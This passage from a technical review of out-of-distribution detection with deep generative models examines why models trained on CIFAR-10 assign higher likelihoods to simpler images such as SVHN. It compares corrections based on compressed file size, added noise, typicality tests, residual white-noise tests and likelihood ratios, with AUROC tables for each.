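A later experiment separates variance from predictability. In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) added faint Gaussian noise to SVHN images and scored them with a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. The noise raised SVHN's pixel variance only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262. The noisy house numbers scored lower than the CIFAR-10 photographs, although by the variance argument they should still have scored higher. The paper gives 0.0064 as the variance of the noise, but pixel variance rose by only 0.00004, which implies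 that 0.0064 is the standard deviation, equal to less than two steps on the 256-step scale.

Lu and colleagues conclude that variance can't explain the reversal. Their experiment is strong evidence against variance as the general explanation. Faint noise hardly changes how much each pixel varies, but it disrupts the relation between neighbouring pixels, which the formula leaves out. Nalisnick and colleagues derived the formula for the special case of constant-volume models, and the experiment doesn't contradict it there because Lu and colleagues' Glow was not constant-volume.

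Entropy does better here. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, ran a similar experiment with a range of noise levels and found that the AUROC on SVHN rose steadily, approaching 1 once the standard deviation passed about 0.01. They explain this with a lower bound on the entropy of the noisy images $q'$:

$$H(q') \ge \frac{d}{2}\log\left(e^{2H(q)/d} + 2\pi e\sigma^2\right)$$

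where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise. A standard deviation of 0.01 is 2.56 steps on the 256-step scale, and noise of that size alone has an entropy of 3.40 bits per dimension. No model, whatever its training data, can give the noisy house numbers an average below that. The Glow of Nalisnick and colleagues scored CIFAR-10 photographs at 3.464, so the bound puts the noisy house numbers almost level with the photographs before the KL divergence adds anything.

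### Compressed file size

Testing whether complexity drives the likelihood of individual images requires a way to measure complexity. The theoretical ideal is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the image, but no algorithm can compute it. In *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) instead used the size of the losslessly compressed file, which gives an upper bound on Kolmogorov complexity. They tried PNG, JPEG2000 and the more recent FLIF.

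Glow and PixelCNN++ models trained on CIFAR-10 were used to score twelve datasets, all converted to 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels. Images of one constant colour got the highest likelihoods, followed by three greyscale datasets with large black backgrounds: Omniglot (handwritten characters), MNIST and FashionMNIST. SVHN came next, and all five ranked above CIFAR-10. Random noise came last. Across all the images, the correlation between likelihood and compressed size was between −0.90 and −0.96, depending on the model and the compressor. For models trained on FashionMNIST, it was between −0.75 and −0.78.

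The constant images and the random noise probably inflate these correlations, because they lie at the extremes of both scales. But Lu and colleagues found the same pattern within CIFAR-10's test set alone. They ranked its photographs by likelihood under a PixelCNN++ and by how well JPEG compresses them, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.90.

Serrà and colleagues also varied complexity. They took images of random noise, averaged the pixels in square blocks, and enlarged the result to the original size. As the blocks grew from one pixel to the whole image, the pictures went from pure noise to a single colour, and their likelihood under the CIFAR-10 Glow rose progressively. They attribute this rise to falling complexity. However, averaging the $n^2$ independent values in an $n \times n$ block also divides their variance by $n^2$, so lower variance could also explain the result, as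 it could in the greying test. The faint-noise experiments are more informative because they raise complexity and leave variance almost unchanged.

Serrà and colleagues suggest that compressed size could replace likelihood as an anomaly score with almost the same results. This holds for SVHN, where Glow's likelihood has an AUROC of 0.083 and PNG file size has 0.077, but not for photographs of traffic signs (0.609 and 0.356) or CelebA's faces (0.621 and 0.414). The model has therefore learned something about CIFAR-10 that file size doesn't capture, although the effect of complexity masks this when the out-of-distribution images are simple enough.

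### Training on the most complex images

A model might give simple images high likelihoods because its training set contains many of them. Lu and colleagues tested this by retraining models on only the 10% of CIFAR-10's training images with the lowest likelihoods, which are also the most complex. They compared how the original and retrained models ranked the test images, using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones. They also trained models on a single complex image and tested untrained models with random parameters. Paired values in the table come from two stages of training.

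| Model | Trained on the most complex 10% | Trained on one complex image | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.89, 0.84 | 0.48 |
| iGPT (an autoregressive model) | 0.80, 0.94 | 0.96, 0.94 | 0.03 |
| PixelCNN++ | 0.91, 0.98 | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.02 |

Glow, iGPT and PixelCNN++ all still gave simple images the highest likelihoods after training only on complex ones. Glow and iGPT did so even after training on a single image. With a single training image, PixelCNN++ instead seemed to rank images by how closely they resembled the training image in colour and texture.

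The entropy identity makes this less strange, because the foreign images' entropy is the same whatever the model was trained on. Training can only change the KL divergence. But the identity concerns averages over a dataset, so it doesn't by itself explain why models rank individual photographs so similarly. Lu and colleagues don't claim to know why.

One exception is a density-like score that Lu and colleagues derived from DINOv2, a network that learns image features but doesn't generate images. The score's ranking of enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs was almost unrelated to that of most other models. On full-size photographs, its ranking agreed with those of the other two models they tested.

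Kim and Yoon found a more direct counterexample when they trained a Residual Flow (a normalizing flow without coupling layers) on FashionMNIST. It usually assigned lower likelihood to MNIST's simpler digits than to FashionMNIST images, with an AUROC of 0.880, and a Glow reached 0.736. Other groups, however, had found that MNIST scored higher. Kim and Yoon had enlarged the images to 32 by 32 pixels and copied the grey channel three times, which may have changed the outcome. Simplicity raises the likelihood, but a large enough KL divergence can still outweigh this effect.

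### Subtracting the compressed size

If complexity distorts the likelihood, one can try to remove its effect. Serrà and colleagues subtract the compressed size from the negative log-likelihood, with both in bits per dimension:

$$S(x) = -\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{d} - L(x)$$

where $L(x)$ is the compressed size. A higher $S$ means that the image looks more foreign. Suppose a house number costs 2.4 bits under the model and 3.0 under the compressor, while a photograph costs 3.5 and 5.0. Their scores are −0.6 and −1.5, so the house number now looks more anomalous, as it should.

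A compressor that uses few bits for an image implicitly treats it as probable. Serrà and colleagues therefore assign the image the probability $p_0(x) = 2^{-dL(x)}$, which makes $S$ a likelihood ratio, the logarithm of $p_0(x)/p(x)$ divided by $d$. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out why such ratios help. Both likelihoods contain the entropy of the incoming images, so it cancels on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[S(x)] = \frac{1}{d}\left[\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_0)\right]$$

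The score is high when the compressor fits the images better than the model does. It therefore depends on the compressor as well as the model.

The table gives the AUROCs for a Glow trained on CIFAR-10.

| Foreign images | Likelihood alone | $S$, PNG | $S$, JPEG2000 | $S$, FLIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.787 | 0.974 | 0.950 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.953 | 0.955 | 0.931 |
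| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.794 | 0.701 | 0.863 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.663 | 0.710 | 0.875 | 0.716 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.683 | 0.757 | 0.736 |

The correction removes the reversal on SVHN and MNIST and improves every other row as well. But the CIFAR-100 results are weaker than they look, because Serrà and colleagues compared the foreign images with CIFAR-10's training images, not its test images. When they treated CIFAR-10's own test images as foreign, the score with FLIF had an AUROC of 0.618 instead of the ideal 0.5. Part of the 0.736 on CIFAR-100 therefore reflects that the images were new to the model, whatever they depict. With PixelCNN++, where this effect is small, the AUROC on CIFAR-100 was only 0.535. That may not be a serious failing, since the two datasets contain similar kinds of objects.

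Whether the method works can depend on the compressor. For a Glow trained on FashionMNIST, the AUROC on MNIST was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000, which is no better than guessing. No compressor was best in every test, since JPEG2000 gave the best result on SVHN.

Serrà and colleagues trained their models only on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, so they didn't test the reverse pairings, in which the foreign images are the more complex ones and likelihood alone already works. Kim and Yoon tested such pairings, using PNG as the compressor. With their Residual Flow, the correction raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.026 to 0.794 for a model trained on CIFAR-10, but lowered the AUROC on FashionMNIST from 0.979 to 0.341 for a model trained on MNIST. With a Glow trained on SVHN, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.992 to 0.527. The last formula suggests that this could happen if PNG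 fits the complex foreign images much worse than it fits the simple training images, because subtracting the file size would then remove too much and make the foreign images look familiar.

### Adding noise to unfamiliar images

Kim and Yoon's correction raises the entropy of foreign images instead of subtracting an estimate of it. In their noise experiment on SVHN, they knew which images were foreign and added noise only to those. A detector doesn't have this information, so their method, Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM), estimates it with a second network.

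The second network is ResNet-152, an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet. SPEM uses it to compute and store a feature vector for every training image. For a new image, SPEM computes the same features and finds their highest cosine similarity $\lambda$ to any stored vector. It then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $(1-\lambda)\alpha$ to the image, where $\alpha$ is a constant set to 0.4 in the main experiments, so images less similar to the training set get more noise. The flow computes the likelihood of the noisy image, and SPEM classifies the image as out-of-distribution if that likelihood is low.

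Kim and Yoon tested SPEM on ten pairs of datasets. They also tried two simpler versions, one that gives the flow only the noise and one that skips the flow and uses the similarity $\lambda$ as the score. The table shows AUROCs with the Residual Flow for four of the pairs.

| Training data and foreign data | Likelihood alone | SPEM | Noise without the image | Similarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
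| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.026 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 0.635 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| FashionMNIST, MNIST | 0.880 | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.945 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

SPEM corrects the reversal on SVHN, and unlike subtracting the file size, it doesn't worsen detection on the pair where likelihood already worked. But similarity alone did at least as well on nine of the ten pairs, so SPEM's performance seems to come almost entirely from the second network. Kim and Yoon don't claim that SPEM beats similarity alone.

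In the version without the image, the flow receives random noise whose strength depends on $\lambda$. It assigns lower likelihood to stronger noise, so its score is essentially a measure of $\lambda$. Kim and Yoon take the result as evidence that entropy, not image content, determines the ranking. The result does confirm that likelihood falls as noise increases, but it isn't evidence that the flow can recognise unfamiliar images.

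To test whether the flow helps when similarity is less reliable, they replaced $\lambda$ with random numbers that were slightly higher on average for familiar images than for foreign ones. On three pairs with SVHN as the training data, these numbers alone had AUROCs of about 0.76, and SPEM raised them to between 0.78 and 0.82, so the flow did contribute something. However, the flow's likelihood for the same three pairs, without added noise, had AUROCs of at least 0.995.

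## Does the training data lie where density is highest?

The entropy identity shows that foreign data can get a higher average likelihood than the training data even under a perfect model. In high dimensions the effect can become extreme, because the samples of a distribution may almost never fall where its density is highest. The standard example is a Gaussian whose $d$ coordinates are independent, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With $d = 3072$, it has as many dimensions as a CIFAR-10 image has values. Its log-density is

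$$\log p(x) = -\frac{d}{2}\log 2\pi - \frac{\|x\|^2}{2}$$

where $\|x\|$ is the distance from the centre. The density is highest at the centre itself, where the last term is zero. But the squared distance of a sample is the sum of 3,072 squared coordinates, each of which is 1 on average, so it comes to about 3,072, with a standard deviation of only 78. Nearly all samples therefore lie between 53 and 58 from the centre, close to $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4$. The log-density there is about 1,536 nats lower than at the centre, so the centre is roughly $10^{667}$ times denser than a typical sample.

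Few samples fall near the centre because there is so little space there. The volume of a thin shell at distance $r$ from the centre is proportional to $r^{3071}$. This growth outweighs the fall in density until $r$ reaches about 55.4, after which the density falls faster than the volume grows. The samples therefore form a thin shell around an almost empty middle, but a filter that accepts the densest points would accept the middle first.

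Discrete data behave the same way. If a coin lands heads three times in four, the most probable sequence of 16 tosses is all heads, with a probability of 1%. Any particular sequence with exactly 12 heads is 81 times less probable, but there are 1,820 such sequences, so 12 heads come up 22.5% of the time. Dieleman's blog post *typicality addendum* (2020) attributes the confusion to people thinking about the number of heads when the question is about one sequence in a particular order.

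### The typical set

Information theorists call the region where samples fall the typical set. Take a distribution $p$ with entropy $H$ and a sequence of $N$ independent samples. The sequence belongs to the $(\epsilon, N)$-typical set if

$$H - \epsilon \le -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(x_n) \le H + \epsilon$$

so its average negative log-likelihood must lie within $\epsilon$ of the entropy. The asymptotic equipartition property states that this average converges to $H$ as $N$ grows. For large enough $N$, the typical set therefore holds more than $1-\epsilon$ of the probability. This is the law of large numbers, because the entropy is by definition the expected negative log-likelihood of one sample.

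For a single sample from the Gaussian above, the condition becomes $\frac{1}{2}\left|d - \|x\|^2\right| \le \epsilon$. A point at distance $\sqrt{d}$ satisfies it for any $\epsilon > 0$, but the centre satisfies it only if $\epsilon$ is at least 1,536. *SCOPED* (2025) describes the shell as the set of points whose negative log-density equals the entropy.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed that the reversal of 2018 has the same explanation. In their view, house numbers have a high density under a CIFAR-10 model but lie outside its typical set, as the centre of the Gaussian does. An all-black image had the highest density of any input they had tested on their FashionMNIST model, yet they never saw the model generate one. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*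 (2024) calls their proposal the Typical Set Hypothesis.

The analogy has a gap because the equipartition property requires a large $N$, and a single image has $N = 1$. The property still applies to a single Gaussian sample because the coordinates are independent, so its log-density is already a sum of 3,072 independent terms. Nalisnick and colleagues mention this in a footnote. The pixels of a photograph are far from independent, so whether one photograph's likelihood is near the average is an empirical question.

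### A test for batches

Nalisnick and colleagues avoided relying on one image by testing a batch of $M$ images that come from the same source. Their test has four steps:

1. Average the negative log-likelihood over the training images, and use the result $\hat{H}$ as an estimate of the entropy.
2. Draw 50 batches of $M$ images, with replacement, from 5,000 familiar images that the model was not trained on. For each batch, compute the distance between its average negative log-likelihood and $\hat{H}$. This resampling is called the bootstrap.
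3. Set the threshold at the 99th percentile of these distances.
4. Flag a new batch as foreign if its own distance, $\hat{\epsilon} = \left|-\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \log p(\tilde{x}_m) - \hat{H}\right|$, exceeds the threshold.

Unlike Bishop's rule, the test rejects likelihoods that are too high as well as those that are too low. The table gives the percentage of foreign batches that the test flagged. It wrongly flagged between 0% and 5% of familiar batches. NotMNIST consists of letters in various typefaces.

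| Model and training data | Foreign data | $M=2$ | $M=10$ | $M=25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, ImageNet | SVHN | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2 | 20 | 74 |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 8 | 69 | 100 |
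| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 56 | 100 | 100 |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| VAE, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 37 | 94 | 96 |
| VAE, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 99 | 100 | 100 |

For Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, the original pair of datasets, the test flagged 42% of two-image SVHN batches and all ten-image batches, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

Larger batches help because averaging $M$ scores divides their standard deviation by $\sqrt{M}$. Suppose familiar images have a standard deviation of 0.7 bits per dimension and a foreign dataset averages 1.1 bits lower. If the scores are roughly normal, a false-alarm rate of 1% requires a threshold about 2.58 standard deviations from the mean. That is 1.8 bits for a single image, so the average foreign image goes undetected. The threshold falls to 0.57 bits for a batch of ten, and the average foreign batch, still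 1.1 bits from the mean, is almost twice that far away.

The test relies less on the theory of typical sets than its name suggests. An ordinary t-test, which checks whether the batch and the training data have the same mean log-likelihood, flagged 44% of SVHN batches of two and all batches of ten. The typicality test also estimates the entropy, $\hat{H}$, from the training data, whereas a model's typical set depends on the model's own entropy. One can estimate that entropy by averaging over images that the model generates, but when Nalisnick and colleagues did this, the results were usually worse. With the FashionMNIST Glow, the test flagged all NotMNIST batches of 25 when $\hat{H}$ came from the training data, but none when it came from generated images. The two estimates should agree if the model fits its data perfectly. Since they evidently differ, the version that works tests whether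 a batch's mean log-likelihood is close to that of the training data rather than whether the batch lies in the model's typical set.

### Foreign images with familiar scores

Larger batches don't help when the foreign images have the same average likelihood as the training data. By the entropy identity, the distance $\hat{\epsilon}$ for a very large batch from a foreign distribution $q$ approaches

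$$\left|H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) - H(p)\right|$$

if $\hat{H}$ is accurate. Foreign data with a lower entropy than the model will pass the test if the KL divergence makes up the difference.

Something close to this happened in three of the experiments. The PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST gave NotMNIST almost the same distribution of likelihoods as its own data, and the test flagged about 1% of batches at every batch size, no more than would be expected from false alarms. A Glow trained on CelebA's faces gave nearly the same likelihoods to faces and to both CIFAR datasets. The distance $\hat{\epsilon}$ was even smaller for the CIFAR images than for held-out faces, so any threshold that rejected the CIFAR images would also have rejected the faces. For a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images per batch.

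Nalisnick and colleagues prove that, given large enough batches, the test detects all foreign distributions except those whose typical sets lie inside the model's. They attribute the CIFAR-100 result to this exception, arguing that CIFAR-10 is a subset of CIFAR-100. That argument seems backwards, because it would place the familiar data inside the foreign data. It's simpler to suppose that the two datasets, which contain similar kinds of photographs, have similar average likelihoods.

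Another test could distinguish NotMNIST images from clothes using the PixelCNN. It compared batches with training images using the gradient of the log-likelihood, which measures how the log-likelihood changes as each pixel changes. The test flagged 36% of NotMNIST batches of two and all NotMNIST batches of ten. However, it flagged only 27% of MNIST batches of ten, while the typicality test flagged all of them.

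The failures also depend on the model. The VAE trained on FashionMNIST recognised NotMNIST almost perfectly from two images, and the PixelCNN and VAE trained on CelebA separated faces from CIFAR photographs better than Glow did. Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that overlapping likelihoods are a fundamental limitation, seemingly worse than the reversed ranking they had reported in 2018, which at least leaves a difference to detect.

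### One image at a time

A deployed system often can't wait for a batch. Choi and colleagues describe a model that serves anonymous users over the internet, where each user may send a single input from a different source. Pooling inputs from different users doesn't solve this, because one image of a house number among nine photographs shifts the batch average by only a tenth of the difference between the two datasets, or about 0.11 bits per dimension for the 2018 Glow model.

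For a single image, the typicality test becomes a two-sided threshold that rejects any likelihood too far from the middle of the familiar range. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, tried this with PixelCNN++, measuring distance from the median familiar score. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, tried it with a continuous normalizing flow, a newer kind of flow that gradually moves points from noise to images along a learned vector field. The table compares the AUROCs of the two-sided threshold and the ordinary one-sided threshold. A dash marks a pair that Wang and colleagues did not test.

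| Training data, foreign data | PixelCNN++, one-sided | PixelCNN++, two-sided | Continuous flow, one-sided | Continuous flow, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.105 | 0.790 |
| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.496 | 0.421 |
| CelebA, SVHN | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.179 | 0.656 |
| CelebA, CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.728 | 0.688 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | – | – | 0.980 | 0.954 |

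The second threshold removes the reversal on SVHN, but with an AUROC of 0.79, the method still scores a random photograph as more anomalous than a random house number 21% of the time. It also makes detection worse on most of the dataset pairs that had no reversal.

The limit comes from how widely the likelihoods of real photographs vary. In the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian, the log-density of a sample has a standard deviation of about 39 nats, which is less than 0.02 bits per dimension. If the likelihoods of photographs varied as little, a house number that scored one bit per dimension lower would be easy to detect. But when Bomatter and colleagues scored CIFAR-10 and SVHN together, the images with the highest and the lowest likelihoods were both CIFAR-10 photographs. The two-sided test ranked CIFAR-10 pictures with plain, constant backgrounds as the most out-of-distribution. The likelihoods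 of CelebA's faces, by contrast, cluster near the middle of CIFAR-10's wide range, so by this measure the faces look more typical of CIFAR-10 than its own images do.

There is also little theory to support testing a single photograph. Wang and colleagues knew of proofs that the log-likelihood concentrates around its mean for only two classes of distribution, neither of which describes natural images. The first is log-concave distributions, such as the Gaussian, whose log-density never curves upward. The second is stationary ergodic processes, which are roughly sequences whose statistics stay the same throughout and can be estimated from any one long run.

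Rejecting high likelihoods also makes detection worse where the original rule works. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) applied the typicality test to tables of measurements, where the reversal is rare. The test did worse than a simple likelihood threshold on every overall measure, though it helped on one dataset, "yeast", where the likelihood alone had an AUROC below 0.5.

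### Where Glow puts its training images

Glow maps images to Gaussian noise, and a perfectly trained Glow would map CIFAR-10 images to a shell about 55.4 from the centre. A detector could therefore flag any image that lands too far inside or outside the shell. Choi and colleagues tried this. The AUROC on SVHN was 0.744, compared with 0.075 for the likelihood, but it was only 0.229 on CelebA and 0.123 on the reduced ImageNet images, where the likelihood had worked.

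They also found that their Glow models placed images, including the training images, inside the shell on average. The average distances from the centre for CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA ranged from 42 to 54, all less than the shell's radius. They suggest that maximum-likelihood training pulls the images toward the centre, where the density of the noise is highest. A detector built around the radius expected for Gaussian noise therefore uses the wrong radius for the training images.

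Nalisnick and colleagues corrected for this by setting the threshold with held-out images, as in their own test, and applied the method to batches. It flagged only 35% of SVHN batches of 25 with the CIFAR-10 Glow, and no MNIST batches at any of the three batch sizes with the FashionMNIST Glow. It did better than their test on some other pairs, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They suggest it fails on SVHN and MNIST because the distance from the centre leaves out Glow's volume term.

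This agrees with the 2018 measurements of Nalisnick and colleagues, in which the high likelihood of house numbers came from the volume term. The total gap of 3,300 bits is about 2,290 nats, which is more than the 1,536 nats between the Gaussian's centre and its shell. Being near the Gaussian's centre therefore can't alone explain the house numbers' high likelihood. If typicality explains it, it must be typicality in the space of images, where nobody knows the shape of the typical set.

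Choi and colleagues' other reason for doubting typicality was that their ensemble detector succeeded on SVHN. That reason is now weaker, because Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce the result with five of their own Glow models.

### Testing for leftover structure

An input can have exactly the right likelihood and still be nothing like the training data. Wang and colleagues give an example for the Gaussian, a sequence of 3,072 values that alternates between two numbers whose squares add up to 2. The squares average exactly 1, so the point lies on the shell and gets a perfect typicality score. But no one would mistake the sequence for random noise, because every value after the second equals the one two places before it. An average log-likelihood near the entropy is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a large batch of data to be familiar.

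They built a detector that looks for such patterns. Subtracting an autoregressive model's average prediction for each pixel from the actual value, and dividing by the standard deviation of the errors, gives a sequence of residuals. If the model is accurate and the image is familiar, the residuals are white noise, meaning that they are uncorrelated with one another. In a foreign image the model leaves some structure unexplained. When a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 processes a portrait, for instance, the face remains more visible in the residuals than it does with a model trained on faces. The detector adds up the squared correlations between residuals:

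$$Q = d\sum_{l}\hat{\rho}_l^2$$

Here $\hat{\rho}_l$ is the correlation between residuals that are $l$ places apart. Wang and colleagues use only values of $l$ that are multiples of 96, the number of values in one row of a colour image, to compare each pixel with those directly above and below it. A high $Q$ marks the image as out-of-distribution.

They also ran the experiment with a single Gaussian fitted to the pixel values. A Gaussian can represent only linear relations between pixels. The table gives the Gaussian's AUROCs, and the last column gives the white-noise results of the autoregressive networks.

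| Training data, foreign data | Gaussian, one-sided likelihood | Gaussian, two-sided likelihood | Gaussian, white noise | Network, white noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| CelebA, SVHN | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| CelebA, CIFAR-10 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SVHN | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
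| Tiny ImageNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

Perhaps the most informative result in the paper is in the first column, where a plain Gaussian reproduces the reversal on SVHN even more strongly than Glow does. The reversal therefore doesn't require a deep network. The white-noise columns show that a model can contain the information needed to recognise out-of-distribution images even when it assigns them higher likelihoods than in-distribution images. Wang and colleagues infer that a model isn't necessarily badly fitted just because its likelihood fails to identify these images.

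But the Gaussian's success also shows that the standard dataset pairs are easy, since linear correlations between pixels are enough to separate most of them. Wang and colleagues made a harder test by removing the vehicles and most of the animals from CIFAR-100 and using the rest as foreign images for CIFAR-10. With PixelCNN++, the AUROC was 0.49 for the one-sided likelihood test, 0.57 for the two-sided likelihood test and 0.58 for the white-noise test. The white-noise test reached 0.84 when they instead ran it on what a VAE had failed to reconstruct. On a further set of GAN images, where the two sources looked more alike, the white-noise test no longer had a consistent advantage. They suspect that no single test will work for every kind of foreign image.

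Bomatter and colleagues applied a similar idea to the noise that their continuous flow computes from an image. They treated the noise's 3,072 values as separate draws from a one-dimensional Gaussian, then checked whether the values had the right distribution and whether they were correlated. The AUROC was 0.946 on SVHN and 0.671 on CelebA, compared with 0.790 and 0.421 for the two-sided likelihood. One weakness of the method is that the flow fails to turn large plain backgrounds into proper noise, even in CIFAR-10 photographs.

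### Atypical points or wrong densities

A model may also be wrong to assign high density where no data lie. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) illustrates this in one dimension, where there is no shell. In its example, the data can't be fitted well by a single Gaussian, and the best fit has a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, as it would for data clustered around −1 and +1. The model's density is then highest at 0, although such a value is highly atypical of the data. According to Bomatter and colleagues, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath likewise rejected the typical-set explanation in 2021 and blamed errors in the estimated densities.

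Telling the two explanations apart requires data whose true density is known. Wang and colleagues trained a VAE on CIFAR-10, treated it as the true distribution, and drew 80,000 images from it to train other models. They made the foreign images by setting half of the VAE's hidden variables to zero, which moves the variables toward the centre of the Gaussian prior. These images had higher densities under the VAE than ordinary samples did, so high likelihoods for them in another model were correct. The one-sided rule therefore fails here even when the density has no error. However, Wang and colleagues chose the foreign images to have this property, so the experiment can't show that house numbers have it too.

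PixelCNN++ correctly gave the foreign images higher likelihoods. An energy-based model, which scores inputs by relative density without computing the density itself, also scored them higher, but its scores for the two groups overlapped much more than the true densities did. On real images, the same kind of model had an AUROC of 0.529 on SVHN, compared with 0.16 for PixelCNN++. If it also understates differences in density on real images, its better result on SVHN may come from estimating density less accurately.

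## Can dividing by a second model's likelihood remove the error?

The typicality tests use only one distribution, that of the familiar data. The benchmark, however, involves two, and Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 which test is best for someone who knows both. If $p_{\text{in}}$ is the density of familiar inputs and $p_{\text{out}}$ the density of foreign ones, the best test flags an input $x$ when

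$$\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} > \tau$$

for some threshold $\tau$. No other test with the same rate of false alarms catches more foreign inputs. This holds at every rate of false alarms, so no other score can have a higher AUROC either, as *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) points out.

The same ratio follows from Bayes' rule, as Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, show. If a share $\alpha$ of all inputs is foreign, the probability that $x$ is foreign is

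$$\frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} \cdot \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{out}}(x)}}$$

For example, if one input in 100 is foreign and an input's ratio is 10, the probability that it is foreign is about 9%. The rarity of foreign inputs affects where the threshold should be, but not which inputs look most foreign.

Bishop's rule uses only $p_{\text{in}}$, but it is a special case of the ratio test. He suggested treating $p_{\text{out}}$ as a constant $c$, and then

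$$\frac{c}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} > \tau \iff p_{\text{in}}(x) < \frac{c}{\tau}$$

A threshold on the likelihood is the best possible test if foreign inputs are spread evenly, and Järve and colleagues defend it on that basis. According to *FLatS* (2023), most detectors that measure an input's distance from the training data implicitly make the same assumption. The theory in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) explicitly assumes that foreign data is equally likely anywhere outside the dense region.

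But an image drawn evenly from the space of all possible images is just random pixels, which Glow easily detected. House numbers are concentrated in a tiny part of that space. *FLatS* illustrates the problem this can cause with familiar data from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and foreign data from one with the same mean and standard deviation 0.1. The ratio of foreign to familiar density is 10 at 0, where the familiar density is highest, and $10 \cdot e^{-49.5}$, or practically zero, at 1. The best test therefore flags the values closest to 0 as foreign, while the likelihood threshold ranks all values in the reverse order. The threshold has an AUROC of 0.063 and the ratio has 0.937, although both use the same perfect model of the familiar data.

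### A background model made from noise

In practice nobody knows $p_{\text{out}}$, so a detector needs a substitute, which Zhang and Wischik call a proxy. They argue that many proposed repairs are ratio tests that differ mainly in their choice of proxy. Serrà and colleagues use a compressor, and other groups use a model of general images or one that captures only local detail. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, fitted their proxy to the training data with noise added.

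They assume that every input consists of a background part $x_B$ and a semantic part $x_S$. In a picture of a shirt, these would be the black surroundings and the shirt. In a text, they would be common words such as "the" and the words that carry the meaning. If the two parts are independent, the likelihood is a product:

$$p(x) = p(x_B)\,p(x_S)$$

The background can dominate this product, so an image with an easily predicted background gets a high likelihood whatever it depicts. Ren and colleagues therefore train a second model $p_{\theta_0}$ to capture only the background, and subtract its log-likelihood from that of the main model $p_\theta$:

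$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \log\frac{p_\theta(x_B)\,p_\theta(x_S)}{p_{\theta_0}(x_B)\,p_{\theta_0}(x_S)} \approx \log\frac{p_\theta(x_S)}{p_{\theta_0}(x_S)}$$

A low likelihood ratio marks the input as out-of-distribution. The background's contribution cancels only if both models fit the background equally well. The main model must also concentrate more probability on in-distribution content than the background model does.

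Suppose the background pixels of a shirt image take 300 bits under either model, while the shirt itself takes 1,500 bits under the main model and 2,000 under the background model. For a digit image, the background pixels take 200 bits under either model, and the strokes take 600 bits under the main model and 620 under the background model. The main model alone assigns the digit a higher likelihood, since the digit image takes 800 bits in total and the shirt image takes 1,800. The log-ratio is 500 bits for the shirt and only 20 for the digit, so the digit looks out-of-distribution under the ratio.

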